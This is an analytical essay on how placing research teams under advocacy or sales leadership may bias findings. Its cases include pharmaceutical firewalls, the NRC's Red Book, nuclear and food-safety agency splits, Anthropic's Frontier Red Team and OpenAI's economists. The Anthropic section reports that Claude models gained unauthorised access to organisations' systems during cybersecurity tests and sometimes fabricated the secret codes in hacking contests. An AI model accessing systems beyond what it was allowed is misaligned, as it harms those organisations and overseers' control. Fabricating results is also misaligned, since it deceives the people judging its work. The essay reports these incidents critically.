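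There seems to be no public measurement of whether any of this made Pfizer's research more accurate. The company's compliance record isn't encouraging. Pfizer signed HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009) before its obligations under a 2004 agreement had ended. The inspector general's register also lists *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Pfizer Inc. (#4)*, which came with a $23.85 million settlement over kickbacks. But settlements usually concern conduct from years earlier, and the ones behind these two agreements were about selling drugs rather than testing them. They give reason to doubt that signing an agreement changes a company, but they don't show whether Pfizer's firewalls protected research.

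### Why the Red Book rejected separate institutions

US agencies that judge whether a chemical causes cancer also decide whether to restrict it. In the 1970s and early 1980s, critics accused the agencies of overstating the risks of substances they had decided to regulate and understating the risks of those they had decided to leave alone. AI labs face much the same accusation, of both overstating and understating risks. Congress asked for a study of whether to separate the scientific work from the policy decisions, whether one organisation could do the scientific work for every agency, and whether all the agencies could follow the same guidelines. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known as the Red Book.

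Two plans for a separate body already existed. A bill in the House of Representatives would have created a body of 15 full-time scientists to settle disputed scientific questions, and its decisions would have bound the agencies. An industry group preferred a part-time panel that could only advise.

The committee that wrote the Red Book distinguished risk assessment from risk management, and its first recommendation was that agencies keep the two clearly distinct. Assessment means determining whether a substance causes harm, how the harm depends on the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the risk is. Management means deciding what to do about that risk, given the costs, the politics and the available technology. At an AI lab, "the model completed three of ten simulated break-ins" would be assessment, and "the state should license such models" would be management.

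But the committee did not want to give the two jobs to separate institutions, partly because assessment is never pure science. Laboratory animals get large doses and people usually get small ones, so scientists may have to choose between several mathematical models to estimate the effects of small doses from those of large ones. An assessor who picks the most cautious model is making a policy choice, and would still be making it in a separate institution. A red team makes a similar choice when it decides how many hints to give an AI model.

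The committee also thought that assessors and decision-makers need to talk to each other. Assessors need to know which restrictions are under consideration to estimate how much exposure each would leave, and decision-makers need to understand how uncertain the estimates are. Where the two already worked in different organisations, the committee saw less of this contact, along with delays and mismatched priorities. The FDA's experiment with a board of three independent scientists had also gone badly. The board heard a dispute over the sweetener aspartame, the parties argued at length about who should sit on it, and after more than a year the commissioner rejected its conclusion.

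The committee compared agencies that organised the work differently and found no clear advantage in any structure. But it had few data and no accepted standard for judging the agencies' practices, so it relied heavily on its members' knowledge and experience and could easily have missed a real difference. It argued quite persuasively that the main problem was how little anyone knew about the chemicals, which no reorganisation would fix.

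The committee recommended written assessments instead of separation. Before each important decision, an agency would publish an assessment showing which conclusions rested on science and which on policy. Independent scientists would review it before the agency acted or decided not to act. Reviewers could not work for the agency, or review a substance if they or their employer had taken a public position on its risks. The committee also wanted common guidelines for choosing between methods when data were lacking. Somewhat like preregistration, these would give assessors less freedom to choose a method after seeing which answer it gave.

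The case against separation applies only partly to an AI lab, because regulators have no product to sell and must defend their decisions in court and to Congress. A lab that kept researchers and lobbyists together to help them communicate, but published no assessment and had no outside reviewers, would be following only the part of the Red Book's advice that suited it.

### Two governments that did separate them

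From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics increasingly said its safety rules were too weak, and by 1974 supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that the two duties belonged in different agencies, according to *Our History*, an official account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In October 1974 President Ford signed a law separating the duties, and the NRC took over the safety work. The rest went to a new energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

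The NRC (2014) has credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry", but it is not a neutral judge of its own creation. In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC then put much more emphasis on operator training and on small equipment failures that could lead to severe accidents. Independence may have left its staff freer to be strict, but they still had to learn which risks to focus on. The accident doesn't prove that the split failed, since nobody knows how the old commission would have done.

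Britain's agriculture ministry was responsible for both the farming industry and food safety when bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, spread through the country's cattle. Ministers reassured the public for years that beef was safe. In 1996 they announced that BSE was the likely cause of a new fatal brain disease in people. The government then moved food safety to the Food Standards Agency, which opened in 2000, answers to Parliament through health ministers, and can publish its advice.

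The public inquiry into BSE, led by Lord Phillips, supports separation less than one might expect. It concluded that the government had not lied about the disease. Officials had sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote, and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. People in a separate agency can make the same mistake. The new agency also gained independence and the power to publish at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from its later record which mattered more.

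Both countries moved a function out of the organisation. An AI company that puts its researchers in a new department hasn't done that, because the old and new departments still answer to the same chief executive. The nearest equivalent would be an outside body that chose and ran the tests.

### Which rule acts where

The rules with the best evidence affect how studies are designed and published. Only firewalls and separate institutions are likely to have much effect on which questions researchers choose to study, and the evidence for them is the weakest.

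| Rule | Points of distortion it acts on | Strength of the evidence | What it would require of an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Design; wording, by fixing the main result in advance | Moderate: successes fell from 57 to 8 per cent in Kaplan and Irvin, but other things changed too | Record the model, tasks, tools, attempts and scoring rule before testing, and log every run |
| Compulsory reporting of results | Publication; timing | Moderate for publication, from Turner and colleagues; weak for timing, since many sponsors miss the deadline | Release the result of every registered test by a fixed date, or give it to a regulator if it is too dangerous to publish |
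| Registered Reports | Publication; design, through early review | Plausible, but little used in major medical journals | Have an outside journal commit to publishing a study before the lab runs it |
| Firewall between medical and sales staff | Question; wording; timing | Weak: no measured effect on research, and Pfizer needed repeated agreements | Bar policy staff from commissioning, editing or delaying studies, and let an outsider check |
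| Written assessment and outside review | Design; wording | Expert judgement, from the National Research Council | Publish findings separately from policy arguments, after review by people with no stake in them |
| Separate institution | Question; design; publication | Weak: two historical cases with no comparison group | Give an outside body access to unreleased models, and let it choose the tests and publish the results |

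## Anthropic's Frontier Red Team inside the policy department, 2022 to 2026

Anthropic deliberately put the people who study its product together with the people who promote it, whereas corporate integrity agreements try to keep such groups apart. In 2025 its Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude models for dangerous abilities, belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder who also directed public policy. In March 2026 Clark handed public policy to someone else but continued to oversee the researchers. The evidence for this case is mostly interviews, company announcements and the team's own publications, because outsiders have nothing like the gabapentin emails.

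### When the testers joined the policy division

Logan Graham, the team's leader, came from the British government, where he had advised the prime minister for two years and written the national AI strategy. In a résumé for a US House of Representatives hearing, Graham (2025) writes that he has led the team since November 2022. He lists research on biosecurity, hacking and autonomy (a model's ability to pursue a goal without human help).

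Policy staff took part in red teaming early on. Clark, then head of policy, wrote in an online forum comment that the Societal Impacts team had led one red-teaming project and that his staff had helped with the paper and some of the research. He added that red teaming was "a great idea to push to policymakers".

It is less clear when the red team formally became part of the policy department. Anthropic listed six teams that worked on AI risks in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, some time after July 2023. It added that a member of its technical staff, a former British official, was leading the work on "frontier threats" outside those teams and launching a new team for it. This was evidently Graham, whose title suggests a technical post but doesn't rule out a place in the policy department.

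The earliest firm date for the red team being in Clark's division is September 2025, when Goldman reported it. Anthropic had published a progress report from the team under the heading "Policy" on its website in March 2025, but the heading is poor evidence of who managed the team, because Anthropic also used it for a research agenda in May 2026, when Clark no longer ran public policy. The team could have moved into his division at any point in the two years or so before September 2025, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare its work before and after the move.

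### What the tests were for

Much of the team's work informed decisions about safeguards under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The team ran thousands of tests in high-risk areas. In May 2025 its assessments led the company to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which no earlier model had needed. This level is for models that would help someone obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons significantly more than a search engine would. It required safeguards to block questions about building such weapons, and tighter security around the model's weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy it.

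Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", so it was acting on suspicion rather than proof. An honestly cautious company would do this, but so would Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who prefers a test that flags too many suspects. Telling the two apart would require measuring how much Opus 4 helps a would-be weapon maker, then doing the same for many other models. The precaution probably had a downside for Anthropic, because such filters tend to block some customers with harmless questions.

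Graham's team also had instructions to publicise its findings, unlike similar teams at other labs. In August 2025 it started its own blog, and its researcher Keane Lucas told the hacker convention DEF CON how Claude had beaten many human competitors in hacking contests. Anthropic's other safety and security teams reported to technical leaders. They included the safeguards team, which works on problems such as chatbots encouraging self-harm. So the team instructed to publicise dangers was the one that studied threats to national security. That could affect which dangers legislators hear about, even if every published result is accurate.

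The tests informed Anthropic's advocacy too. The company had told the White House that it expected "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027", and Clark told Goldman that this forecast came directly from the red team's new tests, such as long hacking tasks with many steps. He trusted the scores because Anthropic had never published the tests, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Secrecy solves that problem, but it also prevents officials from judging whether the tests support the forecast. Clark supplied both the tests and the forecast, and he wanted officials to act on the forecast.

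### The case for the arrangement, and its costs

Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". He said the team produced evidence to guide the company's choices and the public debate, and he hoped publishing it would get others to work on the same risks. He also expected the work to lead to "a far larger market for AI systems", although he said its main purpose was safety.

Jen Weedon, the Columbia researcher who thinks a red team's position shapes its incentives, was more ambivalent. She told Goldman that by putting the team under policy, Anthropic was treating catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. She thought this probably gave the company leverage in Washington but also showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy", though she didn't allege that anyone had changed a result.

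Clark has given some evidence that policy work displaced his other work. He told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, an article for The Verge, that in 2025 he had focused more on policy matters such as California's SB 53 than on AI research and development and other subjects he wanted to give attention to. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this imbalance for an executive with both jobs.

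Hiring also favored policy over red-teaming. The policy team tripled in size in 2025, according to Anthropic. The red team had 11 people in December 2024, when Schechner wrote about it for the Wall Street Journal, and about 15 in September 2025. But good red-teamers may be harder to find than policy staff, and Anthropic might have hired in the same proportions even if the two teams had reported to different managers.

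Who joins the red team could also bias its work, whatever department the team is in. Graham described himself as "AGI-pilled", meaning he is convinced that AI models will keep getting better, and thought the people who choose to join his team are probably more convinced of this than most. Such researchers may look harder for dangerous abilities without encouragement from a policy chief.

### The Anthropic Institute and a new head of policy

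Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute on March 11, 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported. It started with about 30 people and combined the Frontier Red Team with Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI, and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs. Clark took charge of the Institute as head of public benefit, and Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over public policy. Clark told Field that he had changed roles largely because of the pace of AI progress, and he did not present the move as a way to protect the research from lobbying.

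In August the company put a more prominent person, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in charge of advocacy. As its first chief global affairs officer, he is responsible for policy and government relations worldwide. He had helped lead the state study that informed SB 53, a bill Anthropic endorsed. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin's Reuters story *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. The communications chief also reported to her when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) covered the chief's appointment.

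| Date | Executive over the red team | Head of policy advocacy | Common superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Clark | Clark | Clark |
| March 2026 | Clark | Heck | Not announced |
| August 2026 | Clark | Cuéllar | Daniela Amodei or the chief executive, Dario Amodei, depending on whom Clark reports to |

When Anthropic launched the Institute, it did not say who Clark would report to. All three research teams still seem to belong to the Institute. Anthropic (2026) assigned questions to the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts in the Institute's research agenda in May, and its *Economics* page still linked to the Institute in November. In December, however, the company's main *Research* page listed the three teams alongside others such as Alignment and Interpretability, without grouping them under the Institute.

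### How separate the two functions now are

The reorganisation removed one means of influence, because the person who runs Anthropic's advocacy no longer manages the red team. If Cuéllar wants to delay a study and Clark disagrees, they have to take the dispute to someone above them both.

But Anthropic announced no firewall. It didn't say who would approve the Institute's publications, or whether policy staff could request a study or edit a draft. Field asked Clark what would happen when the research made the company look bad. He answered that the co-founders had "similar values" about disclosure, and that he and Dario Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency mattered even if it brought bad publicity. That is an understanding between colleagues, and either of them could change his mind. Anthropic also didn't reserve computing power for the Institute. Clark said the company allocates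 computing power week by week according to "what seems most important", apart from what it needs to train its main models, and that he didn't expect any conflicts.

Anthropic wrote the Institute's research agenda with staff from across the company and with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-member body that is supposed to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic confirmed that Cuéllar, who now runs its advocacy, was a trustee from January 2026 until he took the policy job. He therefore belonged to the body that helped choose the Institute's questions, although he did not yet work for the company and may have contributed nothing.

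Clark still speaks in public about regulation. In June 2026 he spoke to the magazine *Reason* about government oversight of AI and Anthropic's fights with the Trump administration. A month earlier he had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that rival countries would need to talk about AI as they had about dangerous technology in the Cold War. Cuéllar now handles lobbying on particular bills, but an official who hears both men may not distinguish between their roles. Clark is also still involved in politics under his new title, since Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* lists regulation that enforces safe AI development everywhere as one of the company's goals.

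The separation was only partial, which weakens it as a natural experiment. The red team had the same leader and the same boss before and after March 2026. If its reports became less alarming afterward, the reason might be that Clark was no longer responsible for getting bills passed, but it couldn't be a new manager's different views.

Comparing teams within Anthropic could be more informative. The Alignment team also studies the risks of the company's models, but it never belonged to the policy division. Outside experts could rate both teams' reports for spin without knowing which team wrote them. Both teams would have the same funder, as the two tobacco programmes did. Their subjects would still differ, because the red team mostly studies what a model can do and the Alignment team studies how it behaves.

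### Results that could have hurt the company

Anthropic published at least one red team result that weakened the case for new rules, at a time when Clark may already have been running both the red team and policy advocacy. *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported on a year of tests across four model releases. It described "early warning" signs, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology and hacking skills that approached or exceeded an undergraduate's. But it concluded that existing models fell short of the level at which they would substantially increase the risk to national security. One would expect few such results if Clark had bent the team's output to suit his advocacy, although this conclusion probably also suited Anthropic's commercial interests.

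The company published other reassuring results in 2025. Working with the US Department of Energy, it tested whether its models could reveal sensitive nuclear information and found that they could not. Lucas's DEF CON talk also covered Claude's failures in the hacking contests, where competitors prove they have broken into a system by stealing a secret code. Claude sometimes made the codes up.

Dewatripont and Tirole's work suggested that a lab whose policy chief favours strict rules might study attacks and neglect defences. Anthropic doesn't fit that pattern very well. While the red team was in the policy division, the company developed a tool with the Department of Energy to flag dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. By November 2026 the red team's page also listed research on proving software secure and a service that finds flaws in open-source programs. Another item, on the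 Chinese model GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced hacking abilities, does fit the policy agenda, because Anthropic argues for controls on exports to China. That study could be entirely accurate and still reflect a choice of question that helps the company's advocates.

The most damaging disclosure came after the reorganisation. On July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which carried the red team's label, Anthropic admitted that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. The admission could frighten customers, but OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days earlier, which prompted Anthropic to search for its own and probably made the admission less harmful to Anthropic. The news also supported the argument that powerful models need rules.

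In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first search had missed some of the records, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Outside review therefore contributed to the correction, and Clark's change of job had no obvious role in it.

The Institute's economists have also studied their own employer. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that the company had been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, and that by August its AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. These findings are awkward for a company that has to answer legislators' questions about lost jobs. But the study also found that Anthropic was producing more code per person and closing more sales per representative,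 which would appeal to potential customers.

These publications are good evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply bury whatever embarrasses it. They are much weaker evidence against subtler distortion, because both of the awkward findings from 2026 also made AI look powerful. A harder test would be a study finding that the safeguards Anthropic recommends to legislators don't work, or that it exaggerated a danger when it warned them. The March 2025 progress report comes closest, and it was published a year before the separation.

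### Whether safety would come before sales

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the "test of seriousness" was whether Anthropic would put its business interests second to legitimate national security concerns that its policy team raised. He said nobody could know yet, and that the answer would depend on who was leading the company at the time.

In February 2025, before his remark, a controlled trial indicated that an unreleased Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Five members of the red team spent hours on the results but still couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held up the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days, according to Hvylya's account of a TIME investigation. This small case suggests that the testers' doubts could delay a product, at least briefly.

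The company now has far more to lose. Investors valued it at $183 billion when Lin spoke. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the AI safety movement. Clark's fortune was an estimated $23.3 billion after the flotation, according to *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire* (Lake, 2026). He has pledged 80 per cent of his equity to charity, but he can revoke the pledge. A stake that large gives him a reason to care about sales whichever division he runs, and moving the red team out of policy did not remove that incentive.

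Lin's worry that the leaders might change now looks less pressing. Mowshowitz (2026) read the documents for the stock market listing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely and could, together with employees, overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also thought that Anthropic was understating to investors how willing it was to make real sacrifices for safety.

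Lin's test is difficult to apply to a company that expects to profit from caution. Clark told Field that Anthropic had always seen its investment in safety as "not a cost center but a profit center", because "people tend to buy trust". In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company said it does its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. On that view, a ten-day delay might pay for itself. A better test would be a decision that cost Anthropic a lot of money with little prospect of earning it back. Holding its Mythos model back from general release in 2026 could qualify, depending on how dangerous the model was.

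## OpenAI's economic research under its head of global affairs

OpenAI put economists rather than model testers under its head of advocacy. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the company's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, answered to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer. If WIRED was right, Lehane's role combined overseeing research with advocacy. He made his name in damage control, first for President Bill Clinton and later for companies such as Airbnb, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. WIRED also reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish bad news about AI's economic effects. The company denied this, and its publications can be used to partly check the claim.

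### WIRED's report and the company's reply

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after growing frustrated with limits on what his team could publish. He later joined the evaluator METR. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises the WIRED story, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm" in his parting message to colleagues. Gizmodo's paraphrase is stronger, saying that the team was pretty much functioning as the advocacy arm. The difference matters because economists can feel such a tension even when everything they publish is sound.

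WIRED's unnamed sources said that at least one other member of the team had left. Some suggested that OpenAI had become more cautious about subjects such as job displacement and preferred good news, like a finding that AI saved its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message after Cunningham left. He wrote that he didn't want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but that because the company was putting AI into the world as well as studying it, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A company could reasonably want a plan for displaced workers before it announces how many there will be, but that would hold back the results it has no plan for, and those may be the worst ones. Kwon's argument would apply equally if the economists reported to a head of research.

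OpenAI spokesman Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. This doesn't really answer the allegation, since a larger team can also withhold results.

WIRED saw Kwon's message, and the company's denial is on the record. The accounts of Cunningham's message and the growing caution come from people WIRED did not name. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo mentions a particular study that OpenAI blocked or rewrote, or any intervention by Lehane. The gabapentin emails were much stronger evidence, because they identified a trial and recorded a manager's reason for holding it back.

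### Publishing limits before Chatterji arrived

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, resigned in October 2024. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, "but for me the constraints have become too much". He also left because he wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

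Until shortly before Brundage left, the economists were on his team, which advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for much more capable AI. He announced that they would move to Chatterji, whom OpenAI appointed that same month. Brundage therefore ran into the limits before the economists had the reporting line that WIRED described, so that line can't have created the limits. But Lehane's staff may already have been among the reviewers, and the limits may have tightened afterwards.

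Brundage thought it was difficult to be impartial about a company while working there every day. That bias would remain even if Chatterji reported to someone else. The economists had also been close to policy before the move. Brundage's teams had published on AI regulation, started OpenAI's external red-teaming programme, and led work on its first system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

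When OpenAI (2024) announced Chatterji's appointment, it said he would study how AI influences economic growth and "job creation". It hoped the work would help policymakers maximise AI's benefits and prepare for its challenges. The wording emphasised positive effects before he had produced any results, although such a broad announcement did not necessarily limit what he studied.

### What the economists published

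OpenAI was studying AI's economic effects before it released ChatGPT. Its *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022) invited outside researchers to help study what programs that write code would do to workers, firms and society. The next year, OpenAI researchers co-wrote "GPTs are GPTs", an influential paper on which jobs language models could affect. According to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the paper estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent could see more than half affected.

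An affected task might become easier for a worker or no longer require a worker at all, so it is unclear whether these estimates are good or bad news. The paper is therefore a poor baseline for the claim that OpenAI used to publish bad news more freely.

Under Chatterji, the team has published a lot about how people use ChatGPT at work. OpenAI (2025) gave figures for time saved. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) sorted American jobs by how AI might change them, and OpenAI's *Mapping Europe's AI Workforce Opportunity* extended the method to the European Union. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) examined people who use ChatGPT for tasks outside their own occupation, and OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) followed up on it. In the autumn, OpenAI released data in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) and published a study of freelancers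 with the hiring platform Upwork, *Work at the Frontier*.

| Date | Publication | Findings on benefits or job losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | "GPTs are GPTs" | Many tasks exposed to AI, for better or worse |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, economic analysis | Teachers saved nearly six hours a week, and state workers in Pennsylvania 95 minutes a day |
| Late 2025 | Report on time savings | Users saved 40 to 60 minutes a day |
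| April 2026 | Richmond | 18 per cent of jobs at higher risk of automation; employment may fall in another 24 per cent and grow in 12 per cent; less change in 46 per cent |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, European version | Some occupations may face automation, others growth or changed work |
| July 2026 | Chin and Richmond | 16.8 per cent of work messages concerned another occupation's tasks, so roles may broaden |
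| September 2026 | OpenAI, follow-up | Jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same |
| October 2026 | OpenAI, data release | Data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, for others to analyse |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, study with Upwork | Demand for freelancers is shifting; AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours |

Most of these publications rely on data about ChatGPT users. Someone who lost a job to AI may never appear in that data, or may appear only as a user asking for help with a CV. Usage data therefore tends to show benefits more readily than losses, even if nobody chose it for that reason. An independent economist using the same data would face the same limitation.

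Richmond's report is the best test of WIRED's story because it deals directly with job losses. It asks whether AI can do much of an occupation's work, whether the rest needs a person, and whether customers would buy much more if the work became cheaper. The last question can decide whether employment rises or falls. Suppose AI lets an occupation produce the same output with 10 per cent less labour, and its price also falls by 10 per cent. If customers then buy 15 per cent more, the labour needed is

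0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035

times what it was, so employment grows by 3.5 per cent. If they buy only 5 per cent more, the result is 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, and employment shrinks by 5.5 per cent.

Good measurements of how customers respond to price changes don't exist for most occupations, so Richmond used one of OpenAI's own models to estimate them. The report calls these estimates rough. If the model overestimated the response, too many jobs would be put in the growing group, but in the one comparison for teachers, its estimates were lower than the published figure. Economists who studied teachers in Wisconsin estimated that demand rises 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. The model estimated a rise of only 0.3 to 0.45 per cent, which would imply fewer jobs.

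The report's summary contains mild spin. It says that many of the jobs most exposed to AI are more likely to be redesigned or expanded than immediately automated. Of every 100 jobs, 24 would be redesigned and 12 expanded, a total of 36, compared with 18 at higher risk of automation. But employment may fall in the redesigned jobs, while the remaining workers do different tasks. Employment could therefore fall in 42 of the jobs, counting those redesigned and those at higher risk of automation, and grow in 12. The report prints all the figures and mentions the possible decline on the same page. It also states that the figures are not forecasts of job losses.

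OpenAI probably would not have published those numbers if it were determined to suppress bad news about jobs. But the report came out four months after WIRED's story, and the criticism may have encouraged OpenAI to publish it. The report can't show what the company withheld in 2025. Readers also don't know which other studies the team ran, so they can infer little from a missing result.

Richmond checked whether unemployment had already risen more in occupations at higher risk of automation. Between early 2024 and early 2026, it rose by 0.3 percentage points in those occupations and by 0.6 points in occupations that should see less change. That is good evidence against a large effect so far. But Richmond classified unemployed people by their most recent occupation, which leaves out graduates who have never had a job. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, this comparison could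 miss many of the people affected.

### The opposite message from Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, including entry-level jobs. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

Chatterji has been much more reassuring. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reported that he said in February 2026 that AI had so far disappointed companies because workers were giving it tasks that were too small or too big. That summer he told a European Central Bank forum that software jobs had not fallen in the way many people predicted, according to 杨 in *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI cause unemployment?"). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears* quotes him urging people to distinguish the claims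 from "what's actually happening in the data".

The two companies' economists disagree much less than these statements suggest. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models how AI might displace office and other cognitive workers by 2030. In its modest scenario, which could have appeared in an OpenAI report, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent.

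Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fitted a middle scenario in which cognitive employment falls by 4 per cent by 2030. Richmond's report concerns the near term and allows for broader disruption later, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Richmond also cites Anthropic's economists for evidence that people use AI for far less than it can do. Cunningham commented on a draft of the Anthropic Institute's paper.

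Anthropic's economists have also published awkward evidence about their employer, including the finding that it was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”* lists layoffs among its team's subjects, but none of the publications in the table is a comparable study of OpenAI's own workforce.

### Why the contrast has two explanations

Each company's message suits its politics. Anthropic asks for stricter regulation, and people who fear for their jobs may be more willing to support it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that regards most AI safety regulation as an obstacle to innovation. Fear of unemployment would make that position harder to defend. We would expect roughly this contrast if advocates were influencing what economists emphasise.

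But we would also expect it if both companies were sincere, because the evidence is still thin. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff found that labour market effects so far appeared small and somewhat mixed (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). A brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, tracks employment by age among customer service staff and software developers. It calls the timing of the apparent impact somewhat surprising, because the impact began in 2022, when AI models could do very little.

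Economists can honestly disagree about how much to worry, because some are reassured by today's unemployment figures and others are thinking about what models might do in 2030. People also tend to join companies whose outlook they share. A company's politics may follow from its leaders' beliefs about the technology, rather than the other way round.

Suppose the contrast would appear 90 per cent of the time if advocates influenced the economists, and 75 per cent of the time if they didn't. Seeing it should then multiply the odds of such influence by 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2, which would move someone who began at 50 per cent to only about 55 per cent. Private forecasts would be far more informative. If OpenAI's leaders were planning for heavy job losses while telling legislators not to worry, or Anthropic's were doing the reverse, sincere disagreement between the companies could not explain it.

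### Safety research moves closer to product development

OpenAI also reorganised its safety and policy work in 2026. In February it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team that had been due to take over some of Brundage's projects. Joshua Achiam, who had begun building the team in 2024, became "chief futurist".

In June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced that he would lead a new OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. He told Axios that he would help shape both the company's policy on the most advanced AI and its internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). This would be a combined role only if he also directs research, but it could create a similar conflict even if he doesn't. Someone who works on both policy and internal governance might recommend laws the company already complies with, or avoid a strict internal rule in case Congress makes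 it compulsory. On the other hand, he would notice quickly if OpenAI asked governments to require something it didn't do itself. Kwon welcomed him and said it was good that they wouldn't always agree.

*The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's website, includes a disclaimer that the views are Ball's own. *The future of the firm*, by two other employees, Asirvatham and Mokski, has a similar disclaimer and considers whether AI will widen pay gaps and leave workers with less control. Such disclaimers may let staff discuss unwelcome possibilities without first persuading the company to endorse their views.

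The larger change for safety research came in July. As Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics objected that a safety team inside research would have less independence and less power to delay a product.

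This change moved safety research towards product development, not advocacy. Glaese is now responsible for research as well as safety, and improvements to a model are easier to see than accidents that were prevented. Launch dates also put more predictable pressure on testers than politics does. People waiting to release a model nearly always want it to look safe, while a policy chief might want it to look more or less dangerous depending on the upcoming vote. Chen's argument still has some force, because testers who see a model early can ask for changes while there is time to make them.

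### Who manages the economists now

It is unclear whether Chatterji still reports to Lehane. Lehane was still chief global affairs officer in November 2026, when he published a memo on the 2028 presidential election. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that jobs featured in the five questions he wanted candidates to answer. He had also been running communications since January. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Hazelbaker would take over in early December and report to Brockman. If Chatterji kept reporting to him, Lehane was responsible for the economists, the lobbyists and the press office for most of 2026.

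OpenAI's website gives conflicting hints about who manages its economists. The company filed *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), its page for Richmond's report, and the September follow-up under Global Affairs, October's data release under Research, and the Upwork study under Company. A job advertisement for the team, OpenAI's *Economist*, was online in July under Finance. As with Anthropic's red team, such headings are weak evidence of who manages whom. A move to Finance would put the economists further from legislators but closer to people preparing the company for a stock market listing, who might not welcome bad news either.

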